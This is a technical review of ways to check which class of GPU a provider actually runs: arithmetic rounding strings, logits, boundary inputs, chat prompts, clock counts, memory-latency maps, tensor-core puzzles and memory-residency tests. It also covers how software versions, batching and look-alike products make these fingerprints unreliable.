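Counting clock cycles could not distinguish the RTX 3090 from the RTX A6000, which share a chip design, but their strings differ. This is probably because the RTX A6000 has two more SMs, so the library divides the work differently. The A40, which has as many SMs as the RTX A6000, produces the same string as that card. Arithmetic can therefore sometimes distinguish products whose individual circuits are the same.

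The second column shows that the string changed with the software version for every GPU that has results for both versions. A verifier that stores these strings therefore has to know the software version, or keep a record for each version it accepts. Because each string is a hash, changing one bit of one total also produces a completely different string, so the verifier cannot tell a near match from a different GPU.

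Clifford and colleagues also ask how hard such a fingerprint would be to guess, since they use it as a key to lock a model. If one convolution can give at most four distinct results, it contributes at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and ten convolutions contribute at most 20. The true figure would be lower, because a GPU is likely to select the same algorithm for similar convolutions. Even 20 bits allow only about a million possibilities, which a computer can search quickly. That is a serious weakness in a key but not in a label, since six bits can distinguish 64 GPU products.

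Monfared and colleagues use the same test to get a "GPU-class signature". The test suits their purpose because they only need to rule out other GPU models.

### Identifying the GPU from a model's scores

A customer of a language-model service usually cannot run a test program on the provider's GPU, but the service may return some of the model's logits, the scores it gives possible next tokens (words or parts of words). Zhang and colleagues' method, Hardware and Software Platform Inference, looks for the GPU's rounding errors in these scores.

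The verifier asks the model to generate random words. This gives many possible tokens similar scores, or logits, which makes the scores more informative than those for a sentence with an obvious next word. For each generated token, the verifier collects the 256 highest logits. It splits each one, a 32-bit floating-point number, into its sign, exponent and fraction, and treats each part as an integer. For example, −6.5 equals −1.625 × 2². Its sign bit is 1, its stored exponent is 129 (the format adds 127 to the true exponent), and its fraction, 0.625, becomes the integer 5,242,880. The split makes it easier to see patterns in the fraction's bits, some of which appear more often on certain GPUs.

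The verifier collects these numbers from every combination of GPU and software it wants to recognise, using about 60,000 tokens per combination. It then uses them to train a support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between groups of labelled examples and tries to leave as wide a gap as possible on either side. To identify an unknown GPU, the verifier sends it the same kind of request and checks which side of the boundaries the answers fall on.

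Zhang and colleagues ran four main tests on real hardware. In each, the classifier had to identify the whole combination, including the number format and any other software settings that varied.

| Hardware | What else varied | Combinations | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, A6000, L40S | Two number formats, three attention kernels | 18 | 83.9% | 5.6% |
| L40, A40 | Two number formats, two attention kernels, two ways to divide the work among GPUs | 16 | 99.1% | 6.3% |
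| AMD MI300X; NVIDIA H100, L40, A40 | Two number formats | 8 | 97.3% | 12.5% |
| Amazon Inferentia, AMD MI300X, NVIDIA H100 | Two number formats | 6 | 96.4% | 16.7% |

Attention is the step in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones, and several competing kernels perform it. The 18-way test used 256 requests. The classifier was always right when the model used BF16, a 16-bit format with a wider range than FP16 but three fewer binary digits of precision. With FP16, it was right about 68% of the time on average. The gap may arise because having fewer digits makes each BF16 rounding error up to eight times as large. The FP16 figure is still well above chance. A customer who has paid for an A100 would mind only mistakes that confuse one GPU with another, but the published accuracies do not separate these from mistakes that confuse attention kernels on the same GPU.

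The 16-way test is closer to commercial practice. It used rented cloud GPUs and SGLang, a popular program for serving language models, and the classifier received only what the service's interface returned. Zhang and colleagues then grouped the 16 combinations by GPU, L40 or A40, and trained a new classifier to tell the two apart. It was right 98.5% of the time, against 50% by chance. This may be the best evidence for the method, because the classifier had to recognise each GPU despite changes in number format, attention kernel and division of work.

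The tests across vendors are harder to interpret. The 8-way test ran a model with 70 billion parameters on two MI300X chips, four H100s, eight L40s or eight A40s. Dividing a model among more chips changes the order of additions, so the classifier may have relied on the number of chips as much as their type. Only the L40 and the A40 had the same arrangement, and the classifier still identified their combinations correctly at least 92% of the time. In the 6-way test, each vendor's chip used that vendor's own software, so the test does not show that the arithmetic circuits alone would have been enough to tell the chips apart. That may not matter to a customer who wants to know whether an AMD chip has replaced an H100.

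For image classifiers, the method distinguished an A100 from two older GPUs every time. The researchers measured accuracy on the same images they had used for training, reasoning that a verifier would send those images again. The result supports a test with a fixed set of images, but not one that uses a fresh set for every check.

### Inputs on the edge of a decision

Some services return only the final answer, without scores. A difference in the eighth decimal place is then usually hidden, because it does not change which answer scores highest. Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme therefore searched for boundary samples, which are inputs for which the model's two highest scores are almost equal.

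Their search starts from an ordinary image and changes its pixels in small steps that make the model less confident in the correct label. If the label changes, the search reverses direction. The steps become smaller as the scores of the two leading labels converge, and the search ends when they differ by no more than 10⁻⁸ or after 300 steps. In an example that Schlögl and colleagues later presented at a conference, Intel and AMD processors both labelled an ordinary picture "Shirt", with confidence of 0.98742348 and 0.98742346 respectively. For the boundary sample, the Intel processors still output "Shirt", at 0.50000011, but the AMD processor output "Coat", at 0.49999996.

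Such inputs are not easy to find. In batches of 100 boundary samples, the label differed between machines for 48% of samples on a dataset of handwritten digits, 12% on one of clothing pictures, and 3% on one of small colour photographs. A low rate is less of a problem because the verifier can keep only the samples that work.

In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) found similar inputs, called Chimera examples, for different mathematical libraries. In an example from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of them work, the same image might be classified as a "cat" with Intel's library and a "dog" with NVIDIA's. The inputs can consist of whole numbers, so an ordinary image file can store them.

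Zhang and colleagues search for such inputs, which they call border inputs, with two GPUs at once. Suppose that the model chooses label *a* on GPU A and label *b* on GPU B. Let *P*(*b*) be the probability that the model on GPU A gives to label *b*, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the model on GPU B gives to label *a*. The search changes the image to make this loss as large as possible:

*L* = −log *P*(*b*) − log *Q*(*a*)

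A large loss means each GPU gives a low probability to the other's label. At the start both GPUs produce the same label, so the search pushes both outputs away from it and towards the boundary with another. Near the boundary, rounding can push one GPU's output across before the other's, and from then on the same loss drives the outputs further apart. A variant picks a target label *t* in advance and minimises −log *P*(*t*) + log *Q*(*t*), which moves GPU A's output towards the target and GPU B's away from it. With a small number of GPUs, a third version can separate one from all the others at once. Otherwise the verifier has to work through every pair, which means *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs for *N* setups, or 153 for 18.

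With this method, the researchers found border images that separated an RTX 8000 from an A100 in five of seven number formats. The method failed to separate some GPUs with very similar specifications. Once the verifier has suitable images, it only has to send them and read the labels.

The search did not work well for language models. Text can change only by whole tokens, not by tiny amounts as an image can, and the search became unstable as it jumped between tokens. It also needs far more memory than running the model, because it must keep intermediate results to work out how each change to the input would affect the answer.

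### When the model is unknown

In all these tests on real GPUs, the verifier knew the model and could run it on its own reference hardware. Customers of companies that keep their models secret cannot do this. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers on some models and tested them on others. They did this only to identify number formats, such as FP16 and 8-bit integers, and they regard this as a first step towards telling GPUs apart.

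The results were much weaker. Those for image models are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. Random guessing scored 0.144. Border images averaged between 0.147 and 0.345, depending on the model they came from, and logits averaged between 0.486 and 0.677. For language models, the classifier named the right format out of four between 22.7% and 60.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Since GPUs usually differ more subtly than number formats do, there is little reason to expect the method to identify the GPU behind an unfamiliar model.

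### Identifying the GPU from text alone

If the verifier does know the model, plain text may be enough. Rounding differences can change a token in a language model's output, which changes the context for every token after it. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) compares one small language model on an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, two GPUs of the same architecture, with the same software and requests. The tokens differed in about 58% of calls in the main experiments. The model's accuracy changed by at most one percentage point in any configuration, so a user would have had trouble noticing.

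Wimbauer and colleagues turned such differences into a test that needs only a chat window. They could not rely on the unstable search for border inputs, so they wrote prompts likely to leave a model nearly undecided or to exercise a particular part of the software. Their prompts came in four kinds:

- **Rare strings:** the model has to repeat an unusual sequence of characters from earlier in the text.
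- **Yes-or-no questions:** the model has to answer with one word, so a small change in the scores can reverse the answer.
- **Long texts:** the model has to find a number in a passage so long that the software processes it in pieces.
- **Repetition:** the model has to repeat a sentence 100 times, and the verifier counts how many times it does so.

One of the questions was whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. On an A100, the model gave "No" a probability of 62%. On an H100 with different attention software, "Yes" and "No" were tied at 50%. On an H100 with another inference engine (the program that manages requests to the model), "No" fell to 44%. So the engine and attention software can matter as much as the GPU, and the test has to identify all three.

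The researchers built 30 systems from four inference engines, six attention kernels and three GPUs (the H100, A100 and L4). They ran three language models on each system and converted every answer into a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 for "yes" and 0 for anything else. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to identify each component.

At temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the classifier identified the engine, the attention kernel and the GPU correctly every time, with as few as 113 prompts. Identifying the engine reliably took about ten prompts and identifying the GPU took nearly 100, which suggests that the hardware affects the text less than the engine does. But the classifier already had answers from the same 30 systems, so it only had to match each new set of answers to one of them. The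 three GPUs also have different architectures, so the perfect score does not show that text can distinguish two products with the same chip design.

Most chat services use a higher temperature, which makes the model choose at random among likely tokens. The verifier then has to ask each question many times and combine the answers. With 50 repetitions, the classifier identified the GPU correctly an average of 78% of the time at a temperature of 0.3, 59% at 0.6 and 58% at 0.9, compared with 33% by chance. A customer who can set the temperature to zero should therefore do so before running the test. Accuracy also varied greatly by model, and at 0.3 it was 98% for Qwen2.5-7B but only 65% for Qwen3-4B.

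## The case for timing and memory layout as a fingerprint

A verifier can also fingerprint a GPU by measuring how many clock cycles a fixed task takes, how long each SM waits for data from each part of memory, and how much work or data the GPU can handle. As with rounding errors, the verifier needs no key from the manufacturer. It also doesn't have to know which AI model the GPU normally runs. Some of these traits depend on the physical layout of the chip, which a software update cannot change. But the GPU has to run the verifier's own test program, so these methods do not help a customer who can only send prompts to a chat service.

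### Counting clock cycles

The simplest of these tests is the cycle count from Clifford and colleagues, which they call a clock fingerprint. Eight threads compare pairs of numbers in an SM's fast local memory, add some of them, and repeat. The test uses only the number of cycles this takes, which the program measures by reading the GPU's cycle counter before and after the work. It does this in 128 groups of threads, launches the whole set 16 times, and keeps the lowest of the 2,048 counts. Interruptions can only add cycles, so the lowest count should be the most repeatable.

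The program prints the count in hexadecimal, or base 16, where the letters a to f stand for 10 to 15. The RTX 3090's fingerprint is 4b85a:

4 × 65,536 + 11 × 4,096 + 8 × 256 + 5 × 16 + 10 = 309,338 cycles

The A100's count, 4b059, is 2,049 cycles lower, a gap of 0.7%. Since the main loop runs 512 times, the RTX 3090 takes about 604 cycles per pass and the A100 about 600. Such a small gap can identify a class because the count on these GPUs does not vary from run to run. Clifford and colleagues put the error rate of the clock fingerprint below 0.1%.

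| GPU | Fingerprint | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti | 72100 to 723ff | 467,200 to 467,967 |
| P100 | 71900 to 7191f | 465,152 to 465,183 |
| RTX 3090 | 4b85a | 309,338 |
| A100 | 4b059 | 307,289 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 49a59 | 301,657 |
| GH200 | 4787c | 292,988 |

The two oldest GPUs in the table, the P100 and the GTX 1080 Ti, each have a range of counts, but the ranges do not overlap.

Changing the software can shift the cycle count much more than changing the chip. An H100 NVL took 292,988 cycles with CUDA 12.1 and 259,708 with CUDA 11.7, a difference 16 times as large as the gap between the RTX 3090 and the A100. The two CUDA versions probably compiled the same source code into different machine instructions. A verifier could avoid this by sending a precompiled program.

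When the software is held constant, a count of 309,338 rules out an A100, but several products can produce the same count. The test measures only how quickly an SM performs a small task, so it gives no information about the number of SMs or the amount of memory.

### Timing the path to memory

Memory delays reveal more of the chip's layout. The V100 has a single 6 MB L2 cache. From the A100 onwards, NVIDIA's large data-centre GPUs have much bigger L2 caches split into two partitions, as Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling*. Each SM is closer to one partition and waits longer for data from the other.

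A GPU normally hides such delays by starting many reads at once. To measure them, a program uses dependent loads, in which each value read is the address of the next. Each read must finish before the next can start, so the total time divided by the number of reads gives the average delay. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) describes this kind of test on an H800, a Hopper GPU. Reads from an 8 MB array took one of two typical times, depending on whether the data was in the near or the far partition. Reading the array in random order showed the two partitions more clearly than reading it in equal steps.

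Alpay and Alpay make this measurement from every SM. Their program places one group of threads on each SM, and each group reads its SM's number. The groups take turns, so traffic from one SM does not slow another. To identify the class, the program fills most of the GPU's memory with a buffer and picks 64 addresses spread evenly across it. Each SM then times repeated reads from each of these addresses, using an instruction meant to bypass the caches.

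The result is a matrix of delays, with a row for each SM and a column for each memory region. The H200's matrix has 132 × 64 = 8,448 delays. On a B200, one full set of measurements took about 2.5 seconds.

### Splitting the SMs into two groups

If a chip has two partitions, the rows of the matrix should fall into two groups. SMs on one side have short delays to some regions and long delays to the rest, and SMs on the other side have the reverse. Alpay and Alpay find the groups with the Fiedler vector, a standard tool for dividing a network into two parts with weak connections between them.

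One way to build the network is to connect every pair of SMs, *i* and *j*, with a weight *w*ᵢⱼ that is large when their delays follow a similar pattern. The method then gives each SM a number *x*ᵢ, choosing the numbers that make this sum over all pairs as small as possible:

Σ *w*ᵢⱼ (*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)²

The numbers must add up to 0 and their squares must add up to 1, so the method can't give every SM the same number. A large weight between two SMs penalizes giving them different numbers, so similar SMs get similar numbers. The resulting list of numbers is the Fiedler vector, and the method splits the SMs into two groups by the sign of their numbers.

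Suppose there are four SMs. SMs 1 and 2 are similar, with a weight of 1, and so are SMs 3 and 4. Every other pair has a weight of 0.1. Giving ½ to SMs 1 and 2 and −½ to SMs 3 and 4 makes the sum 0.4, because only the four weakly connected pairs have different numbers. Grouping SM 1 with SM 3 and SM 2 with SM 4 would raise the sum to 2.2. The Fiedler vector therefore gives the first grouping.

This method can divide any chip in two, even one with no partitions, so Alpay and Alpay also calculated the correlation between the delay patterns of the two groups. A value near −1 means that regions close to one group are far from the other, while a value near 0 means that the patterns are unrelated.

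| GPU | SMs in each group | Correlation | Extra delay across the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | No partition found | 0.00 | None |
| H200 | 66 and 66 | −0.95 | 31 cycles |
| B200 | 74 and 74 | −0.76 | 30 cycles |

On the B200, reads took 278 cycles within the same piece of silicon and 308 across the two.

A clear split rules out a V100. It is less useful for separating the H200 from the B200, since both have two equal groups and almost the same extra delay. Their correlations differ, but Alpay and Alpay tested only one GPU of each model. SM count distinguishes the two more reliably, with 132 on the H200 and 148 on the B200.

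### The same layout on other chips

Other researchers have found the same two-part layout with different tests. Fan and colleagues timed reads from about 100,000 random addresses on H200s and B200s. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines the H20, another Hopper GPU. The table shows the typical delays in clock cycles.

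| GPU | L2 cache, near | L2 cache, far | Main memory, near | Main memory, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 276 | 446 | 530–570 | 700–750 |
| H200 | 309 | 466 | 490 | 655 |
| B200 | 364 | 725 | 552 | 920 |

Crossing to the far side adds about 165 cycles to a main-memory read on the H200 and about 370 on the B200. These gaps are much wider than the 30 or so cycles that Alpay and Alpay measured, and they clearly separate the two GPUs.

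The difference between the studies may come from caching. Alpay and Alpay measured delays of 278 and 308 cycles on the B200, shorter than even the near L2 delay in the table, so their reads probably came from the cache despite the instruction meant to bypass it. Fan and colleagues found that when an SM reads from the far partition, the GPU keeps a copy in the near one, so repeated reads could hide most of the delay that distance adds. Whatever the cause, a verifier should use the same program for enrolment and for later checks, because two reasonable programs can give very different delays on the same GPU model.

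The number of SMs on each side is less reliable as a class fingerprint because manufacturers disable defective SMs, and the defects are in different places on each chip. Fan and colleagues found B200s with splits of 70/78, 72/76 and 74/74, and H200s whose two sides differed by up to 12 SMs. A verifier that required a 66/66 split would reject some genuine H200s. It should check for two partitions and the correct total number of SMs, but allow the split to vary.

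Wang and colleagues found two partitions in the H20, the H100 and the A800 (an Ampere GPU), but only one in the RTX 4090. They also counted the slices of each L2 cache, which are sections that handle requests independently:

| GPU | L2 partitions | L2 slices |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2 | 96 |
| H100 | 2 | 80 |
| A800 | 2 | 40 |
| RTX 4090 | 1 | 36 |

The H20 and the H100 have the same architecture and two partitions each, but a test can tell them apart by the number of slices.

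To count the slices, Wang and colleagues used atomic additions, which update a number in memory in one uninterruptible step. The slice that holds the number performs the addition, so two additions in the same slice delay each other. On the H20, they tested every ordered pair of 1,024 addresses, and 12,288 pairs collided. If the addresses were spread evenly over *S* slices, there would be 1,024² / *S* collisions, which gives *S* = 85.33. The number of slices must be whole, so the addresses could not have been spread evenly.

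Wang and colleagues concluded that the GPU sorts addresses into 128 groups and then assigns the groups to 96 slices. Sixty-four slices get one group each, and the other 32 get two. The chance that two addresses share a slice is then

64 × (1/128)² + 32 × (2/128)² = 3/256

and 3/256 of 1,024² pairs is exactly 12,288. A verifier could enrol the pattern of collisions itself and would not need to work out the number of slices.

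The rule that assigns addresses to the two partitions also varies by product. According to Fan and colleagues, the H200 and the B200 use 16 bits of the memory address to choose a partition, while the PCIe H100 uses 14. They could work out the rule for a new GPU in about ten seconds by flipping one address bit at a time and checking whether the delay changed.

### Whether the delays stay the same

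A fingerprint is useful only if it stays the same while the GPU does other work. Alpay and Alpay kept an RTX 5090 fully loaded for six hours, with about 26.5 GiB of its memory in use, and measured the delays from all 170 SMs roughly once a minute. Over 358 sets of measurements, a typical SM's delay varied by 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average. Every set had a correlation of at least 0.9997 with the first, and the overall average changed by 0.029 cycles.

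They also loaded an RTX PRO 6000 with 60, 80 and 90 GiB of data. The average delay was about 350.5 cycles at both 80 and 90 GiB, so the amount of data in memory made little difference.

These runs timed reads from the L2 cache rather than running the partition test, and the RTX 5090 has only one L2 partition, so they do not directly test the two-way split. They do show that a GPU under load can still give precise and repeatable delays. The extra 30 cycles on the B200 is more than 300 times the variation on the RTX 5090, and the wider gaps that Fan and colleagues measured would leave even more room for noise.

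*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) found similar stability. Cache delays on an L40 and an RTX 5090 drifted by less than 0.4 cycles over an hour at full load. The L40's cache has no partitions, but the average delay still ranged from 250 to 307 cycles depending on the SM, because some SMs are farther from the cache than others.

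The detailed map of delays is too specific to serve as a class fingerprint and works better as an individual one. Two L40s had almost the same average delay, 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but the correlation between their maps was only 0.63. A verifier that compared the full map with one from a reference L40 might reject all other L40s.

Broader features of the map are more promising for identifying a class. The pattern of delays repeats every 12 SMs on the L40 and every 10 on the RTX 5090, which matches how the SMs are grouped on each chip. The average delays per SM, converted to nanoseconds, also fall into separate ranges for the two GPUs, even though both have a nominal 96 MiB of L2 cache. Alpay and Başaran would need to test more GPUs of each model to show that these features are typical of the class.

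### Puzzles for the tensor cores

Another way to check a GPU's class is to see whether it can do enough work in a given time. Monfared and colleagues designed puzzles that make the tensor cores multiply large matrices. A GPU without tensor cores, or with slower ones, should take longer.

For each puzzle, the verifier sends a fresh random value. The GPU uses it to generate two matrices, *A* and *B*, multiplies them to get *C*, and calculates a cryptographic hash whose input includes *C*. If the hash is below a target number, the GPU has solved the puzzle. Otherwise it tries again with two new matrices. If the target gives each attempt a 1 in 2ᵈ chance of success, the GPU needs 2ᵈ attempts on average. In the tests on an H100, each matrix had 32,768 rows and columns, so an attempt took about 35 trillion multiplications.

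The verifier must check that *C* is correct without repeating all that work. Freivalds' algorithm, published in 1977, does this with a random vector *r* of zeros and ones. The verifier multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares the answer with *C* times *r*. If *C* = *AB*, the two must be equal. Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes far less computation than multiplying two matrices.

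For example, suppose that *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). The correct product has rows (2, 3) and (4, 7), but the GPU returns (2, 3) and (4, 8). The four possible choices of *r* give these results:

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | No |
| (0, 1) | (3, 7) | (3, 8) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (5, 11) | (5, 12) | Yes |

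For any wrong answer, at least half of the possible vectors will expose the error. If *C* has an error in some column, changing the matching entry of *r* from 0 to 1 changes the result of the comparison in the affected row. The error can therefore cancel out for at most one of those two values. After *k* independent rounds, the chance of missing an error is at most 1 in 2ᵏ. Monfared and colleagues used five rounds, for a chance of at most 1 in 32. For matrices of the size they used, five rounds take about 16 billion multiplications. Recomputing *C* would take roughly 2,200 times as many.

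Because of rounding, even an honestly computed *C* will differ slightly from the exact product, so the verifier has to allow a small tolerance. Monfared and colleagues also suggest modular arithmetic, which uses whole numbers and gives exact results, but the verifier would then have to make sure the work still ran on the tensor cores. At 32 bits per number, *C* takes up 4 GiB, and sending it over a network could take longer than solving the puzzle. The prover could first send a hash of *C*, which would stop the timer, and then send the matrix.

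Solving time also depends on luck, because a GPU may find a solution on the first attempt or need many more attempts than usual. A verifier therefore has to use the total time for several puzzles. Monfared and colleagues recommend at least 20 and give a formula for the time limit. If a GPU that just meets the required speed is to be falsely rejected 5% of the time, the limit for 20 puzzles is about 28 times the average time that GPU takes to solve one. Under this rule, a GPU half as fast as required would still pass about 7% of the time, and one a third as fast about 0.2%. Using more puzzles would reduce these errors.

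A pass rules out GPUs that are clearly too slow, but not faster ones. A failure is harder to interpret because the GPU may be busy. When Monfared and colleagues ran language models on the H100 alongside the puzzles, the puzzles took longer, and larger models caused longer delays. The delays were useful for their main purpose of detecting how heavily someone was using a GPU. A verifier who only wants to know a GPU's class should run the puzzles while the GPU is otherwise idle.

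They also tested puzzles that require a long chain of calculations, each starting from the previous result. The GPU repeatedly squares a large number and keeps the remainder after dividing by another. More processors cannot speed up a single chain, and solving times vary much less than for the matrix puzzles. These chains run on the GPU's ordinary arithmetic circuits, so they could help identify a GPU whose tensor cores are fast enough but whose other circuits are too slow.

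### Checking how much memory the GPU has

Memory size can distinguish GPU models that compute at similar speeds. A machine might report a false size, so Monfared and colleagues have the GPU store a large amount of data and then check that it can read the data quickly. They call this a VRAM residency test.

The verifier fills a buffer in the GPU's memory with random data, which the operator cannot compress. At an unpredictable time within the next two minutes, the verifier sends a fresh random value. The GPU uses this value and the stored data to compute a memory-hard hash, which needs many reads from scattered places in memory. The verifier checks the hash and how long it took to arrive.

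If the GPU doesn't have enough memory, the operator can keep some of the data in the host's memory. The GPU then has to fetch it over PCIe, the connection between the GPU and the rest of the machine, which is much slower than the GPU's own memory. The extra time is roughly the amount of data fetched divided by the connection's speed.

Monfared and colleagues tested this on an H100 with a 60 GB buffer. Across 550 measurements, the answer took at least 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in host memory than when it was in the GPU's memory. That delay is longer than a typical network round trip between continents, so even a distant verifier might notice it. They could still see the gap when they ran the test remotely.

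A pass with a 60 GB buffer would be strong evidence that the device is not an RTX 3090 or an RTX A6000, which have less memory. It would not rule out an A100 with 80 GB, or a newer GPU with more memory than the H100. The experiment also compared the GPU's memory only with host memory. Data stored on a second GPU with a fast link to the first might arrive sooner than data from host memory, and the 350-millisecond gap does not show how easily a verifier could detect the use of a second GPU.

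The test occupies memory that the customer may want to use. When Monfared and colleagues ran a 72-billion-parameter model alongside it, the model and the test's buffer did not both fit on the H100, so some of the test data moved to host memory and the test's answers became visibly slower. The verifier has to leave the buffer in place to monitor use of the GPU, but could finish checking the GPU's class before the customer's job starts. Monfared and colleagues also propose masking the test data with the GPU's arithmetic fingerprint, so that the answer would depend on the class as well as the amount of memory. They have not set time limits for accepting or rejecting an answer, or measured error rates.

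### Combining several traits

Each of these tests rules out different GPUs, so a verifier can learn more by combining them. A test program can measure or closely estimate each of the following specifications, which Fan and colleagues list for five data-centre products.

| GPU | SMs | L2 cache | L2 partitions | Main memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | 6 MB | 1 | 32 GB |
| A100 | 108 | 40 MB | 2 | 80 GB |
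| H100 PCIe | 114 | 50 MB | 2 | 80 GB |
| H200 | 132 | 60 MB | 2 | 141 GB |
| B200 | 148 | 126 MB | 2 | 180 GB |

A program can measure the L2 cache by reading increasing amounts of data until the data no longer fits and the speed drops sharply. On the H200, the drop comes at about 39 MB rather than 60 MB, because each of the two cache partitions also stores copies of data from the other. On the B200, it comes at about 82 MB. GPUs with a single partition, such as the V100 and the RTX 5090, can use their full L2 capacity. The point at which the speed drops therefore depends on both the size of the cache and its layout.

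Suppose a seller claims to offer an H200. The V100, the A100 and the H100 PCIe would fail a 100 GB residency test because they don't have enough memory. The B200 would pass that test, but its main-memory latency across the two partitions would be too high, its L2 speed would drop at 82 MB instead of 39 MB, and it would have 16 more SMs than an H200.

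## How reliably fingerprints tell GPU classes apart

A measured fingerprint can mislead a verifier even when two GPU classes have clearly different specifications, as the H200 and B200 do. GPUs of different classes sometimes give the same result, which lets a cheaper product pass the check. GPUs of the same class can also give different results after a software update or when a server is busier. The published experiments include examples of both failures, but most are too small to show how often either would happen in practice.

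### Products that look alike

Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish the RTX 8000 from the RTX 2080 Ti by logits, and their search for border images failed in all seven number formats. Clifford and colleagues measured the same clock fingerprint, 301,657 cycles, on both GPUs. Both use NVIDIA's TU102 chip design and have similar numbers of tensor cores. A memory test should distinguish them easily, because the RTX 8000 has 48 GB and the RTX 2080 Ti has 11 GB.

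An appendix by Clifford and colleagues shows how common such overlaps are. The 16 products it covers produce only five different clock counts with PyTorch 2.2 and CUDA 12.1. The arithmetic test separates them better, producing 13 different strings.

| Clock cycles | Products | Different arithmetic strings |
|---|---|---|
| 292,988 | H100 NVL | 1 |
| 309,338 | RTX 3080, RTX 3090 Ti, RTX A6000, A40 | 2 |
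| 310,876 | RTX 3070, RTX A4000, RTX A4500, RTX A5000 | 4 |
| 311,900 | RTX 4080, RTX 4090, RTX 5000 Ada, RTX 6000 Ada, L40S | 4 |
| 313,438 | RTX 4070 Ti, RTX 4000 Ada | 2 |

The groups do not follow chip designs exactly. The RTX A5000 uses the GA102 design, like the RTX 3080, but has the same count as the RTX 3070, which uses a smaller design. The appendix lists the RTX 4090 twice with the same software, once at 311,900 cycles and once at 309,338, which is also the count for each of four Ampere cards. The second entry may be a mistake, since the RTX 4090 matches other cards of its own architecture, Ada Lovelace, under CUDA 11.7. If that entry is correct, cards of two different architectures can have the same clock count.

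The 16 products form 120 pairs. The two products have the same clock count in 23 pairs (19%) and the same arithmetic string in four (3%). These four pairs come from two groups: the A40, RTX A6000 and RTX 3090 Ti, and the L40S and RTX 6000 Ada. The products within each group also share a clock count, so running both tests would not separate any of the four pairs.

The products in each group have the same number of SMs, 84 in the first and 142 in the second. With older software, the RTX A4000 and the RTX 4000 Ada, which have different architectures but 48 SMs each, also produced identical strings. The string therefore seems to depend mainly on how the library divides work among the SMs, and a verifier who has already counted the SMs may learn little from it. Memory size would separate the RTX 3090 Ti from the other two cards in its group. The verifier would need a finer measurement to separate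 the A40 from the RTX A6000, such as memory speed, which NVIDIA rates at 696 GB per second for the A40 and 768 for the RTX A6000.

GPUs of different architectures can also produce identical results by coincidence. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven matrix multiplications in 32-bit arithmetic on an A100, an L40S and an H100. With NVIDIA's library, the A100 and the H100 gave identical results in three of the seven cases, and the H100 and the L40S did in two. The library had apparently selected the same kernel for both GPUs in each of these cases. A verifier should test matrices of several shapes, because two architectures might give identical results for any one shape.

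### How software changes the fingerprint

The RTX A6000 appears in the appendix with more software versions than any other GPU. Neither of its fingerprints stays the same throughout.

| PyTorch | CUDA | Clock cycles | Start of arithmetic string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 11.1 | 309,338 | f51e6d27 |
| 1.13 | 11.7 | 280,154 | 5bcb8550 |
| 2.0 | 11.8 | 280,154 | 5bcb8550 |
| 2.1 | 11.8 | 280,154 | 68085f05 |
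| 2.1 | 12.1 | 309,338 | 68085f05 |
| 2.2 | 12.1 | 309,338 | 68085f05 |

The clock count depends on the CUDA version. It fell by 9% with CUDA 11.7 and returned to its old value with 12.1. The arithmetic string changed between PyTorch 2.0 and 2.1 even though CUDA stayed at 11.8, then stayed the same when CUDA was updated to 12.1. A verifier who records only the CUDA version or only the PyTorch version could therefore mistake an update for a different GPU.

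Many CUDA updates have no effect on results. Cankaya found that A100s gave bit-identical results for a language model with CUDA 12.8 and 12.9, and Zhang and colleagues found no difference between the CUDA versions they tried on an RTX 8000. However, Cankaya also found that the model's internal values differed by 1–5% between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1. NVIDIA's release notes listed relevant changes to the matrix library between 11.8 and 12.1, but none for the A100 between 12.8 and 12.9, so a verifier could use such notes to decide when to re-enrol its reference GPUs.

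Cankaya also compared A100 cards from two cloud providers and found identical outputs when the software matched. This is encouraging for a class fingerprint because it suggests that manufacturing variation does not affect the arithmetic. However, one provider's cards were the PCIe version and the other's were the SXM version, so a customer could not use the test to learn which version they had rented.

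Some software, such as TensorFlow, can change a GPU's results without an update because it picks whichever algorithm is fastest. When Cooper and colleagues repeated a similar search for the fastest kernel on one GPU, the search picked a different kernel for one of nine matrix shapes because several were almost equally fast. A server that repeats this search when it restarts could then have a different arithmetic fingerprint.

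They also found a false hardware difference caused by a change of date. The standard prompt format for Llama 3.2, one of the models they tested, inserts the current date. When their experiments ran past midnight, identical questions became slightly different inputs, and up to 37.6% of the comparisons between GPUs showed differences that disappeared once they fixed the date. A verifier who enrols a GPU on one day and tests it on another could also mistake a date change for a hardware difference.

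### The effect of other customers' requests

Language-model services usually process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can affect rounding. *LLM-42* (2026) describes most GPU kernels for language models as deterministic but not "batch-invariant", meaning that the same batch always gives the same result, but the result for one request can change with the number of other requests in the batch.

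Zhang and colleagues had to use the same batch size at enrolment and at the check to tell GPUs apart. Some border images worked at a few batch sizes, but none worked at all of them. They suggest preparing separate images and collecting separate logits for each common batch size. A customer of a busy service doesn't control the batch size and usually doesn't know it. The verifier would therefore have to compare each answer with several records, which raises the chance that a GPU of the wrong class matches one of them.

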